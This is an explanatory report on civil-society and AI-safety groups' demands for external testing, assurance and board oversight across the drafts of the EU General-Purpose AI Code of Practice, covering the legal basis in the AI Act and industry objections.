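# AI safety and civil society demands for independent oversight in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

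## What the Code is, who helped to write it, and what independent oversight can mean

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for "providers", the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU law that has placed duties on them since 2 August 2025. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", and the argument over independent oversight was almost entirely about that chapter.

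### The law behind the Code

Under the Act, systemic risk is risk that comes from the capabilities of the most powerful models and can spread at scale, harming public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

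None of the four duties specifies who does the evaluating. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closest, referring to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". It also gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of a risk-management policy. Much of what the groups later asked for has to rest on those two phrases, which offer little support. A company can read "internal or independent external" as leaving the choice to the company, while a campaigner can answer that in-house testing alone is not "appropriate" for the most dangerous models. When the first draft of the Code proposed outside testing, the technology news site The Decoder pointed out that the Act did not itself provide for such audits. The demand was therefore open from the start to the legal objection that a code meant to spell out a law should not add to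 it.

*Article 56* of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, but no company has to sign one. A provider that signs may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) replaces it. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged this Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

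A signatory can follow the Code and still face the question of whether it has met its duties under the AI Act. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". People close to the process are sometimes imprecise about this. The managing director of SaferAI, one of the groups introduced below, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 reserves that benefit for harmonised standards.

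### How the drafting worked

The AI Act gives providers and other groups different roles in preparing a code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". Recital 116 is even looser, providing that the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" them.

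In practice, the AI Office invited wider participation than it had to. It called for participants in July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the online kick-off on 30 September, according to the European Commission's page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These participants formed the Plenary, which was divided into four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with the assessment of systemic risk, the third with technical safeguards and the fourth with governance inside the company. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. The demands for independent oversight fit best in the fourth group, and the drafters also put the involvement of independent evaluators in the governance chapter of the first draft.

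Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. The AI Office selected them for expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, chaired the third working group, and Marietje Schaake, a technology policy fellow at Stanford, chaired the fourth. The Plenary commented on the text but never voted on it, so a group with a demand had to persuade the chairs.

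Oliver and colleagues report 427 submissions to the opening consultation, which closed in September 2024, followed by 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs published those drafts on 14 November and 19 December 2024, and a third on 11 March 2025. The final text came more than two months after the statutory deadline of 2 May.

In its call for participants, the European Commission (2024) described providers as the "main addressees" of the Code and promised them workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, in addition to their seats in the Plenary. Laura Caroli, who had worked on the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament, expected these workshops to matter most. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS after the first draft, she reported that model providers made up 4 percent of the Plenary, industry 21 percent,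 and academics and individual experts more than two-thirds. Those figures leave at most about a twelfth of the seats for everyone else, including civil society organisations. Because the Plenary included so few providers, she reasoned, the "true, unfiltered interactions" would happen in the workshops.

Views differ on how this turned out. The Dutch group ALLAI complained in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that a limited number of open feedback rounds gave way, in the final stages, to "multiple closed-door workshops" with providers, and that the result relied heavily on what companies already did. In *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos (2025), counted more than ten such workshops and saw nothing wrong with them. He argued that few people know anything about managing the risks of frontier models, and that an expert-driven process was a large part of why the Code succeeded.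 The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry groups found the text too restrictive, while civil society found the drafters too deferential.

There is a fair case for the provider workshops, since only providers can sign a code and they know best what is feasible. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs also planned extra workshops with civil society for the last round. But the Commission promised minutes of the provider workshops only to Plenary participants, so the public cannot compare what companies asked for there with what they got.

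### The groups and their two kinds of worry

Seven organisations come up repeatedly in this story. They overlap in what they asked for and differ in what they fear.

Four of them are concerned mainly with catastrophic risk, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that its developers can no longer control. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from advanced technology. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, wrote with Caroli in July 2025 against delaying the rules. They argued that many companies already do much of what the rules contain. SaferAI specialises in risk management. It publishes ratings of companies' safety frameworks and also advises governments and companies, and Campos says that it co-wrote the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. This work gives SaferAI useful inside knowledge of the industry, but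 it also means that SaferAI has clients there. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. Pour Demain is a think tank with Swiss roots and an office in Brussels. There is little public record of its involvement, though Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute in their policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*.

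Two other groups start from fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) took part in the Plenary and in working groups one, two and four. It objected mainly that the third draft had made it optional to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy. ALLAI, whose president, Catelijne Muller, was a selected expert in the process, concentrated on the safety chapter. It holds that safety practice often leaves rights out or treats them as a purely technical matter. It also rejects most risk managers' premise that a company may sort systemic risks into acceptable and unacceptable ones, because it considers no systemic risk acceptable and a commercial actor the least suitable party to decide.

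The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, does not clearly belong to either group. In the institute's statement on the third draft, its director, Gaia Marcus, called the Code "a crucial mechanism" for defining providers' obligations and linked it to good social and economic outcomes.

Both kinds of worry apply to the choice of which risks to test for. An outside evaluator tests for the risks on a list, so whoever writes the list decides much of what the evaluator can find. For example, a group that cares about discrimination gains little from an independent test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, however rigorous the test is. A joint civil society letter of March 2025, published by the digital-rights organisation CDT (2025), objected to the third draft on the grounds that independent assessments would lose some of their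 value if they covered only the risks that providers had identified.

### Four demands in one company

"Independent oversight" can mean at least four things, and companies, campaigners and drafters did not always distinguish between them. Suppose that a company called Northlake is about to release a model capable enough to fall under Article 55. As a signatory of the Code, Northlake has a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk. Under this Framework, a model that can give a beginner real help with a dangerous pathogen may be sold only with a filter that blocks 99 percent of requests for such help.

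Before the launch, Northlake lets an outside laboratory test the model. This is external evaluation, which examines the model itself. The testers find that the model has the dangerous knowledge and that the filter stops nearly every attempt to get at it. The value of this finding depends on the time and access Northlake gave them. Testers with three days and the ordinary public interface will learn less than testers with a month who can switch the filter off. In April 2026, long after the Code was finished, the Future of Life Institute (2026) was still pressing the Commission to write specific forms of such access into the rules for the Commission's own proceedings.

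In launch week, paying customers complain that the filter blocks harmless biology questions, and an engineer loosens it. The laboratory has finished testing by then, so someone has to examine the company to find the change. That means reading the logs, interviewing staff, comparing what Northlake did with what its Framework promised, and judging whether the promise was good enough. This is external assurance, in which an outside party gives an opinion on whether a company's risk management is adequate and whether the company follows it. Testing and assurance don't replace each other. If the Framework had never mentioned pathogens, an auditor who checked only whether Northlake kept its own rules would have passed it, while the laboratory might have caught the problem. The first draft of the Code conflated the two. Its measure on independent testing included among its stated purposes "to provide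 assurance to external actors", as quoted by The Decoder.

Board-level accountability means that Northlake's management body, its top leadership, has to deal with both reports. If they went to the product manager who wanted the launch, little might happen. The management body consists of executives, who run the company, and supervisory directors, who oversee them. A committee of supervisory directors receives the laboratory's and the auditor's findings and answers for what Northlake does about them. The directors cannot test a model themselves, so their oversight can only be as good as the information they receive.

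Only employees know some of that information. A colleague saw the engineer loosen the filter. Whether she says so depends on what happened to the last person who objected, and on whether her bonus is tied to the launch date. Risk culture consists of the habits and incentives that determine whether staff speak up and whether leaders act on what they hear. It is the hardest of the four to put into a code. It is much harder for an outsider to verify that anyone trusts Northlake's whistleblowing policy than to verify that the policy exists.

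Large companies in other industries often organise these internal roles by the Three Lines model, which is based on the idea that those who gain from a launch should not be the only ones to judge whether it is safe. The first line is the people who take the risk and manage it day to day, which at Northlake means the teams that train and sell the model. The second is a risk or compliance department that sets limits and monitors and challenges the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board, so that executives cannot bury its findings. The final Code assigns roles in a similar way, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* groups them under oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance.

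However, Northlake employs everyone in all three lines. An internal auditor is independent of the product team but not of the company. A provider could set up all three lines and still have no external assurance, so a text that strengthens internal audit does not meet a demand for an outside auditor.

The two external demands are also difficult to meet in practice. Caroli noted at the time of the first draft that qualified independent evaluators were scarce. Assurance also lacks shared standards like those financial auditors use, so an auditor at Northlake would have to work largely from a Framework that Northlake wrote.

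### What the public record can show

Most of the Plenary's written feedback is not public. The survey form on the first draft, the European AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), stated: "Your responses will be kept confidential". Each organisation could file one response, within two weeks of publication. Participants were asked to rate each measure, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be", and then to give reasons and suggestions. Answers on transparency and copyright could run to 2,000 characters, but answers on the taxonomy of systemic risks, and on how providers should identify those risks, were limited to 500, or about eighty words. The chairs signed declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

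The remaining evidence is what the groups chose to publish themselves. Participants could attach documents to the survey, and some released longer papers. ALLAI (2024), for instance, published "supplementary input" on the first draft for working groups two, three and four. Such papers are good evidence of what a group wanted and when, but weaker evidence of its influence. If a group asks for outside testing in November and stronger wording appears in December, the group may have caused the change, or forty academics may have asked for the same thing in the closed survey. A group's public silence is just as hard to interpret, because a group with no public statement on board accountability may have filed a detailed one in confidence.

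## The first and second drafts, November 2024 to February 2025

The chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024), published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024. It was a 36-page sketch, and the chairs included boxes of open questions under the governance measures. Measures 15, 16 and 17 bore most directly on independent oversight.

Under Measure 15, signatories would make their executives responsible for addressing systemic risk and their boards responsible for overseeing it, "such as by establishing a risk committee". The chairs asked whether this should depend on company size and whether they should give more examples.

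Under Measure 16, a signatory would assess once a year whether its Framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, then present the result to the board. The chairs did not define "adequate" or say who should carry out the assessment, so a company could have used its own staff.

Measure 17 went furthest. Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties, and would also allow independent testing after release. The measure said that experts "may" also review the Framework and the safety report on each model (later called the Model Report), which would have been a form of external assurance, but an optional one. The chairs were unsure how firm to make these provisions. They asked when outside assessment before release would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who counted as a suitable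 evaluator, and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

A wary provider could have read two other provisions as the start of a licensing system. Under Sub-Measure 14.3, companies would set out when a release needed input or authorisation from outside parties such as the AI Office. Under Sub-Measure 20.3, they would send the safety report to the AI Office before making the decision the report concerned, in particular before a launch.

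The governance measures did not address risk culture. The closest was Measure 19, on whistleblowing, and its only concrete step was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one was operating.

### What the groups asked for

In a short published summary of its submission on the first draft, CAIDP asked for periodic independent assessments throughout a model's life and for "accredited, conflict-free third-party evaluators". Accreditation would mean that an outside body vetted the evaluators, whereas Measure 17 left open who would decide that an evaluator was suitable. CAIDP also asked for research safe harbours, which protect outside researchers from being sued or cut off for testing a model in good faith. It wanted all general-purpose models to undergo risk assessments before deployment, which is more than the AI Act requires. None of the twelve recommendations in the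 summary concerns boards.

ALLAI's president, Catelijne Muller, and a junior associate, Alice Teilhard De Chardin, wrote its comments. They did not discuss boards or outside assessors either, although they addressed part of the paper to the governance working group. ALLAI started from what it called "Question 0", whether a system should exist at all, and wanted the Code to bar providers from developing or deploying a system that posed a systemic risk. It also wanted a formal way for the public to report worrying model behaviour, such as deception. In response to the chairs' question about company size, ALLAI said that small firms should face equally rigorous testing.

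ALLAI criticized the first draft for repeatedly calling for "best-in-class" evaluations without saying what those were. It warned that inexperienced providers would settle for minimal tests and believe they had complied. Independent evaluators would also have struggled to know what to measure against.

CDT (2024) instead opened by arguing that the list of systemic risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over present harms to fundamental rights.

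SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society do not seem to have published comments on either draft, though they may well have submitted some through the confidential survey. The best evidence of what the safety groups wanted in these rounds is second-hand. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, from early 2025, Laura Caroli reported that "long-termist" organisations, her term for the civil society groups most concerned with existential risk, still believed that outside assessment should be mandatory, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. She did not name the organisations, so it is unclear which groups were still making this demand in January.

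### The second draft inside the company

Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November. On 19 December, the chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which was twice as long as the first. They warned that they had not had time to deal with everything, and that both changed and unchanged text could still be revised. They followed most of the contested provisions with a note explaining what they had changed and why.

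Commitment 14, which replaced Measure 15, would have signatories allocate responsibility across the whole organisation, including both functions of the management body. They would give separate responsibilities to the people whose work creates systemic risk, those who oversee that risk, and those who provide "independent assurance" that the company is handling it adequately.

The details were in a list of "potential" performance indicators. A larger company, following the Three Lines model, would have a Chief Risk Officer with a well-staffed risk department. Its supervisory directors would have a risk or audit committee, and an internal audit team would report directly to the directors responsible. A small firm would need only one responsible executive and a few responsible directors. In either case, the directors overseeing risk would have access to at least everything the company documented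 for the AI Office. But the chairs described all the indicators as preliminary, so a company that signed this text would have committed itself to clear responsibilities but not necessarily to a Chief Risk Officer.

The draft now mentioned risk culture by name, in a single sentence where the chairs "encouraged" signatories to set the tone from the top, let staff challenge decisions, and reward caution and the internal flagging of risks. In the Northlake example, that sentence applies to the colleague who saw an engineer loosen the safety filter. The draft had no indicator for checking whether Northlake had acted on it. The chairs said they had added the internal audit function and the passage on culture in response to stakeholders who wanted robust oversight, but did not identify them.

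Commitment 15 replaced the yearly assessment of the Framework with two checks. A company would check at least every six months whether the Framework was adequate, and six months after putting a model on the market, it would check whether it had followed the Framework. The chairs now listed questions to answer, including whether the company had kept up the safeguards described in its Model Report. Answering that question would reveal Northlake's loosened filter.

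However, the commitment allowed either internal or external assessors, so the company's own staff could do the assessment. A positive report from an external auditor was only one of the possible indicators. Another was that the assessments "yield a positive result", which gives an in-house assessor an incentive to reach one. The results would go to the supervisory directors, so the commitment met the demand for board-level accountability more fully than the demand for external assurance.

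### When an outsider had to test the model

The first draft had a general duty to ensure independent testing before release. In Measure 16.1 of the second draft, the chairs turned this into a decision for the provider to make for each systemic risk it had identified.

A provider would have to bring in a qualified outside assessor for a risk under either of two conditions. The first was that it lacked enough evidence that its model added no risk beyond that of the systemic-risk models already on the EU market, perhaps because the model had new capabilities or different safeguards. The second was that it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because it had no access to sensitive national security information. Otherwise, the provider could do the assessment in-house. Its Model Report had to explain whether either condition applied.

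A company that needed an assessor but could not find one could rely on its own assessment and justify this in the Model Report, provided it had searched early and in good faith.

The assessor could be the AI Office, another government body or a private organisation. Unless the AI Office had already recognised them, assessors had to know the relevant field of risk and have adequate information security, and those running model evaluations needed technical skill and experience. Assessors also had to be sufficiently independent of the provider, with contract terms that protected their impartiality and a policy on conflicts of interest. These requirements resemble what CAIDP had asked for, but the chairs wrote that all stakeholders had wanted more detail on who was qualified, so the resemblance is poor evidence of CAIDP's influence. The provider would still choose the assessor and have to justify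 its choice.

Suppose Northlake's new model could help a beginner with a dangerous pathogen. If a rival's model on the EU market already gave the same help behind an equally good filter, Northlake could cite that model and test its own in-house, provided it had the expertise. This would hold even if nobody independent had ever tested the rival's model. The comparison would also become easier to pass as more dangerous models came onto the market, because each one would raise the level of risk against which the next provider measured its own. But the burden of proof lay with the company, so if Northlake could not tell whether its model was more dangerous than the rival's, it would need an outsider to test it.

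The condition about expertise is weaker, since a company that does not understand a risk may not realise this. Both conditions relied on the provider to assess itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute evidently saw this as a defect, because it later welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude".

The second draft gave outsiders who tested a model much better terms than the first. They would get sufficient access, time, resources and information about the model. They could report their results independently, and the provider would guarantee not to retaliate, for example by restricting their access. Outside review of a company's Framework and Model Reports comes closest to external assurance, but the draft only "encouraged" signatories to arrange it.

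Under Measure 16.2, which covered testing after release, providers of closed models would create a safe harbour for independent researchers. Those who followed agreed rules would get "secure and non-restrictive access" to the released model, and providers would not restrict what these researchers published as long as they disclosed problems responsibly. The suggested indicators were access within 30 days of a formal request, freedom to publish after a 60-day notice period, and protection from legal or financial consequences for work done in good faith. The chairs noted that few respondents had objected to this measure in the first draft.

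### Pre-approval and the shortage of assessors

The main dispute was over testing before release. According to the chairs' note on Measure 16.1, providers feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", said the market for assessors was immature, and thought outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous. Other stakeholders still insisted on sufficient, mandatory external testing before deployment.

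The fear of pre-approval has some basis. If a company may not launch until an outsider has finished testing, a slow or unwilling outsider has a veto in practice, and the AI Act does not provide for one. The chairs responded by making the Model Report due only at deployment and by letting providers reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement. They also rewrote the provision on outside authorisation so that a company had only to disclose whether outsiders had any say in its decisions. After these changes, little of the objection remained. A provider could receive an alarming result, record why it disagreed and launch the same day if its own Framework allowed it, though the AI Office could read about the disagreement.

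The shortage of assessors was a stronger argument against a firm duty, because a duty that nobody can carry out either delays launches or sends companies to unqualified testers. The chairs' concern about the shortage seems sincere, since they were stricter where a market already existed. In Measure 12.2, on cybersecurity, signatories committed to "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party", with no test of whether the risk was new and no fallback. For model evaluations, the chairs tried to increase the supply of assessors by allowing those from outside the EU and planning a list that the AI Office would keep up to date. But a firm duty would have guaranteed customers for new testing organisations, and the fallback for model evaluations reduced the pressure on companies to help the market grow.

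The chairs justified the two conditions by their reading of Recital 114. In effect, they defined its phrase "as appropriate" to mean that companies cannot always decide for themselves whether to use outsiders, but have no general duty to use them.

Caroli called the change on external evaluators probably the most notable concession to industry in the second draft, and said providers would use outside assessors before release only in residual cases. She seems right about how often outsiders would test. Supporters of mandatory testing lost on that point, but gained on who the testers would be and how freely they could work. Caroli also explained that the drafters could not push much harder because signing was voluntary and, she warned, a code made "against" industry would have no legitimacy.

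Providers did not see the second draft as a victory. The written survey closed on 15 January 2025, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists the providers' workshop with the chairs for the following week. Several companies, which the paper does not name, also endorsed a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked confidential. Google's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's digital ministry on 25 February. The paper is public because of an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

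The companies objected to almost every provision described above. They wrote that the Code should not dictate reporting lines or audit functions, which made up most of the substance of Commitment 14. They wanted to delete Commitment 15, arguing that its assessments resembled "compliance audits" and took resources away from reducing risk. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper from the provider side, also opposed the six-monthly assessments and proposed that companies report updates only when a model's risks had shifted significantly.

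Both papers objected to the words "non-restrictive access". The joint paper called such access and deeper access to a model's internals a "red line", citing risks to security and intellectual property. Its endorsers wanted to limit outsiders to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and to decide whether results became public. So a measure that had met few objections in November became one of the most contested once the chairs spelled out the details. The security worry is reasonable for a model's internals, since every outsider with deep access is another way for the model to leak. It does not justify requiring an assessor to get the company's permission to publish. The companies defended that requirement by saying that publication could discourage providers from cooperating.

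The companies also proposed changing Measure 16.1. The second draft required outside assessment if there was a possible new risk or if the developer lacked in-house expertise. The companies wanted it to be optional, and encouraged only when both conditions held. The largest developers employ many of the people who know most about testing these models, so the encouragement would seldom have applied to them.

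## The third draft and the campaign over it, March to early July 2025

On 11 March 2025, the chairs published a third draft that made outside testing harder for companies to avoid. The second draft had required an outside assessor only under two conditions. Commitment II.11 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* instead required signatories to obtain independent external assessments, including model evaluations, before putting a systemic-risk model on the market, "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". After release, they would also help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments. Northlake, the example company, would have needed an outside laboratory to test its new model unless it could make a case for an exemption.

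The changes to governance are harder to judge. Under Commitment II.10, signatories would allocate responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the company, give the people responsible enough resources, and promote "a healthy risk culture". This was stronger than the second draft, which had only encouraged companies to work on their culture. But the chairs also dropped the performance indicators, which had included a Chief Risk Officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team, and told participants not to expect indicators in the final Code. Dropping an indicator did not always remove its content, since the chairs moved parts of some copyright indicators into the *Third Draft*'s Measures, the detailed provisions under each commitment. Still, the wording of Commitment II.10 mentions neither a board nor an auditor.

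Commitment II.9 left it to companies to assess whether their own Frameworks were adequate and to update them. Unlike the second draft, its wording did not also cover whether the company had followed its Framework. The closest thing to external assurance was in Commitment II.14, under which signatories would answer the AI Office's questions about how they were carrying out the Code, in interviews if necessary. A regulator that knew to ask about Northlake's loosened filter could do so under this commitment.

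The chairs also proposed, in Measure II.9.2, that a provider send the AI Office its forecasts of a model's capabilities, the risks it expected and its plans for managing them, four weeks after first notifying the Office about the model. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German lobbying register, objected that training would usually still be under way, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. That is a fair objection to using forecasts as evidence of a finished model's safety, but they would also give the AI Office something to compare with the later Model Report, and time to prepare questions.

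The third draft gave employees who spoke up only narrow protection. Under Commitment II.13, signatories would not retaliate against workers who took information about systemic risk to the AI Office or to national authorities. The commitment would not cover a worker who first told her company's directors, although a healthy risk culture is supposed to encourage employees to do so.

### Who chooses the risks

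Most of the civil society criticism in March was about the chairs' decision to move risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and privacy violations, onto a list that providers only had to consider. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that a provider would select one of these risks for full assessment only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

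In *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, a group of organisations and individual experts asked for these risks to go back on the mandatory list. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office and the children's rights group 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed, which shows that the complaint had support beyond groups that focus on fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not sign.

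In the letter, CDT welcomed the stronger commitment to external assessment, but noted that Measure II.11.1 would only require assessors to examine the systemic risks the provider had identified. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. If Northlake's new model had this flaw, and Northlake decided that discrimination was not specific to the model's advanced capabilities, the laboratory could test for the pathogen risk and report accurately on it without ever examining how the model treats speakers of the dialect. Northlake could then truthfully tell customers that independent experts had assessed every systemic risk it identified.

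This seems right, but only for part of the draft. Providers could not drop the risks on the mandatory list, which included loss of control over a model, so outside tests for those risks would have been as useful as before. The signatories were careful to write that the limit would undermine "some potential benefits" of external assessment. A testing laboratory may also be the wrong party to check whether a company has picked the right risks. That requires judging the company's risk management, which is external assurance. The signatories were in effect asking for a small amount of it without using the term.

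The chairs had defended the optional list partly by arguing that other laws dealt better with these risks, including the EU's data protection rules and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. CDT answered that the Act requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a model provider without such a service would not have to do one. The chairs had also argued that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks. The letter's signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited sought to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

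Two other organisations focused on transparency and the list of risks, and did not mention outside assessors in their published summaries. CAIDP called the optional treatment of fundamental rights "unacceptable" and asked the chairs to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil society on 24 March, but found that the draft still had significant shortcomings for consumers.

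The third draft would also have given the public less information. The second draft had encouraged providers to publish their Frameworks and Model Reports with sensitive parts removed. Under the third, they would publish information only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk, which CDT described as making non-disclosure the default. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers still had to disclose whether outside input, including from governments, had informed their decisions about a model.

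### How much the draft asked of companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's stricter rule on external assessment, which it called "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny", but thought the chairs had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft and seemingly cut back whistleblower protection. Because the draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised to do, the institute expected it to serve for now as a "useful compliance tool" but not to raise standards much.

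In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues, including SaferAI's Siméon Campos, compared each measure in the draft's safety section with public documents from more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not assess whether any company would comply with the law, and they took no position on the Code's merits.

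The comparison weakens the claim that the safety section as a whole was unworkable, since several competitors had already written down something similar to most of it. It is weaker evidence of what companies do in practice, because a company can describe outside testing in its framework and still give the testers only three days. The finding is also a problem for campaigners, because a code changes less if it closely resembles existing practice. The draft could have changed practice most on outside assessment, since even companies that already used outside testers could decide for each launch whether to invite them.

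In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) wanted to go further by making outside assessment the rule for every systemic-risk model. Interface, the European think tank where Lisa Soder worked, published their statement on 20 March. Amin Oueslati was at The Future Society. They used "third-party assessment" to mean both an independent review of a provider's risk management and a series of tests on the model, so their proposal covered external assurance as well as external evaluation.

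Soder and Oueslati would have allowed one exemption, for a provider that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. The third draft let a model escape outside assessment if it was safe enough, whereas interface's rule would have left the assessor to determine whether it was safe. Under interface's proposal, the AI Office would accredit assessors, checking that they were competent and independent and could keep commercial secrets. CAIDP had asked for accredited evaluators in November, but its published summary had not specified who should accredit them. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office and member states to help build the market for assessors through grants and competitions, and to explore government testing bodies of their own.

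The four-week limit was meant to allow for the shortage of assessors without discouraging new ones from entering the market. Whether it would have worked depends on the accreditation scheme. Without an official list, a company could define "qualified" so narrowly that its search was bound to fail.

Soder and Oueslati's historical examples are less convincing. They cited Enron and Wirecard as proof that companies cannot be trusted to check themselves, but both companies had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. These scandals are better evidence for vetting assessors than for having them. They also made a more original argument about the small European firms that build products on these models. Such firms have too little bargaining power to demand proof of safety from a large provider, so a mandatory assessment would give them information they could not otherwise get.

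### Does the AI Act leave the choice to companies?

Industry objected mainly on legal grounds. The unsigned paper in the German register argued that the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but prescribes no method, and that recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". Like the companies' joint paper on the second draft, it said the Code should merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only under narrow conditions. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, published on the technology trade association CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, went further. It stated that legislators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act, but cited no document. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, reported that some industry bodies also found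 the assessments "burdensome".

The industry paper is right about Article 55 but less accurate about the recital. The words "as appropriate" do not specify who decides what is appropriate, and the paper adds the idea that providers choose. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a right to test in-house, so the AI Office could still conclude that in-house testing was not enough for a particular model.

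Industry's better argument is that Article 55 doesn't require outside assessment. The legislators did write that requirement into the law for large online platforms, medical devices and machines, which Soder and Oueslati cited as cases where EU law brings in outside assessors. The omission suggests that a code requiring outside assessment of every systemic-risk model would have gone beyond the Act. This objection applies more strongly to Interface's proposal than to the third draft, because Commitment II.11 exempted models that were safe enough. The third draft's rule and the second draft's narrower one are both plausible readings of "as appropriate". The Act doesn't settle which is better, so the chairs had to make a policy choice.

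The Disruptive Competition Project also argued that few companies would sign if signatories had to do more than the Act required, because signing would leave them worse off than companies that stayed out. This argument does not depend on the recital, but it holds only if the AI Office would accept in-house testing from non-signatories, and in spring 2025 nobody knew how strict the Office would be with them.

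### The last weeks before publication

The third draft was the last on which the whole Plenary could comment, and the written survey on it closed on 30 March. For the next three months, campaigners defended or attacked the March text while the chairs were already rewriting it.

On 25 June, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, CAIDP and, according to ALLAI's *Open Letter*, ALLAI's president. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* reports that the signatories asked for mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to launch quickly could not decide the result. They also wanted regular updates to the Code and an emergency procedure for amending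 it if a large-scale threat was imminent. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their complaint that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" around new models. Neither account mentions boards or risk culture.

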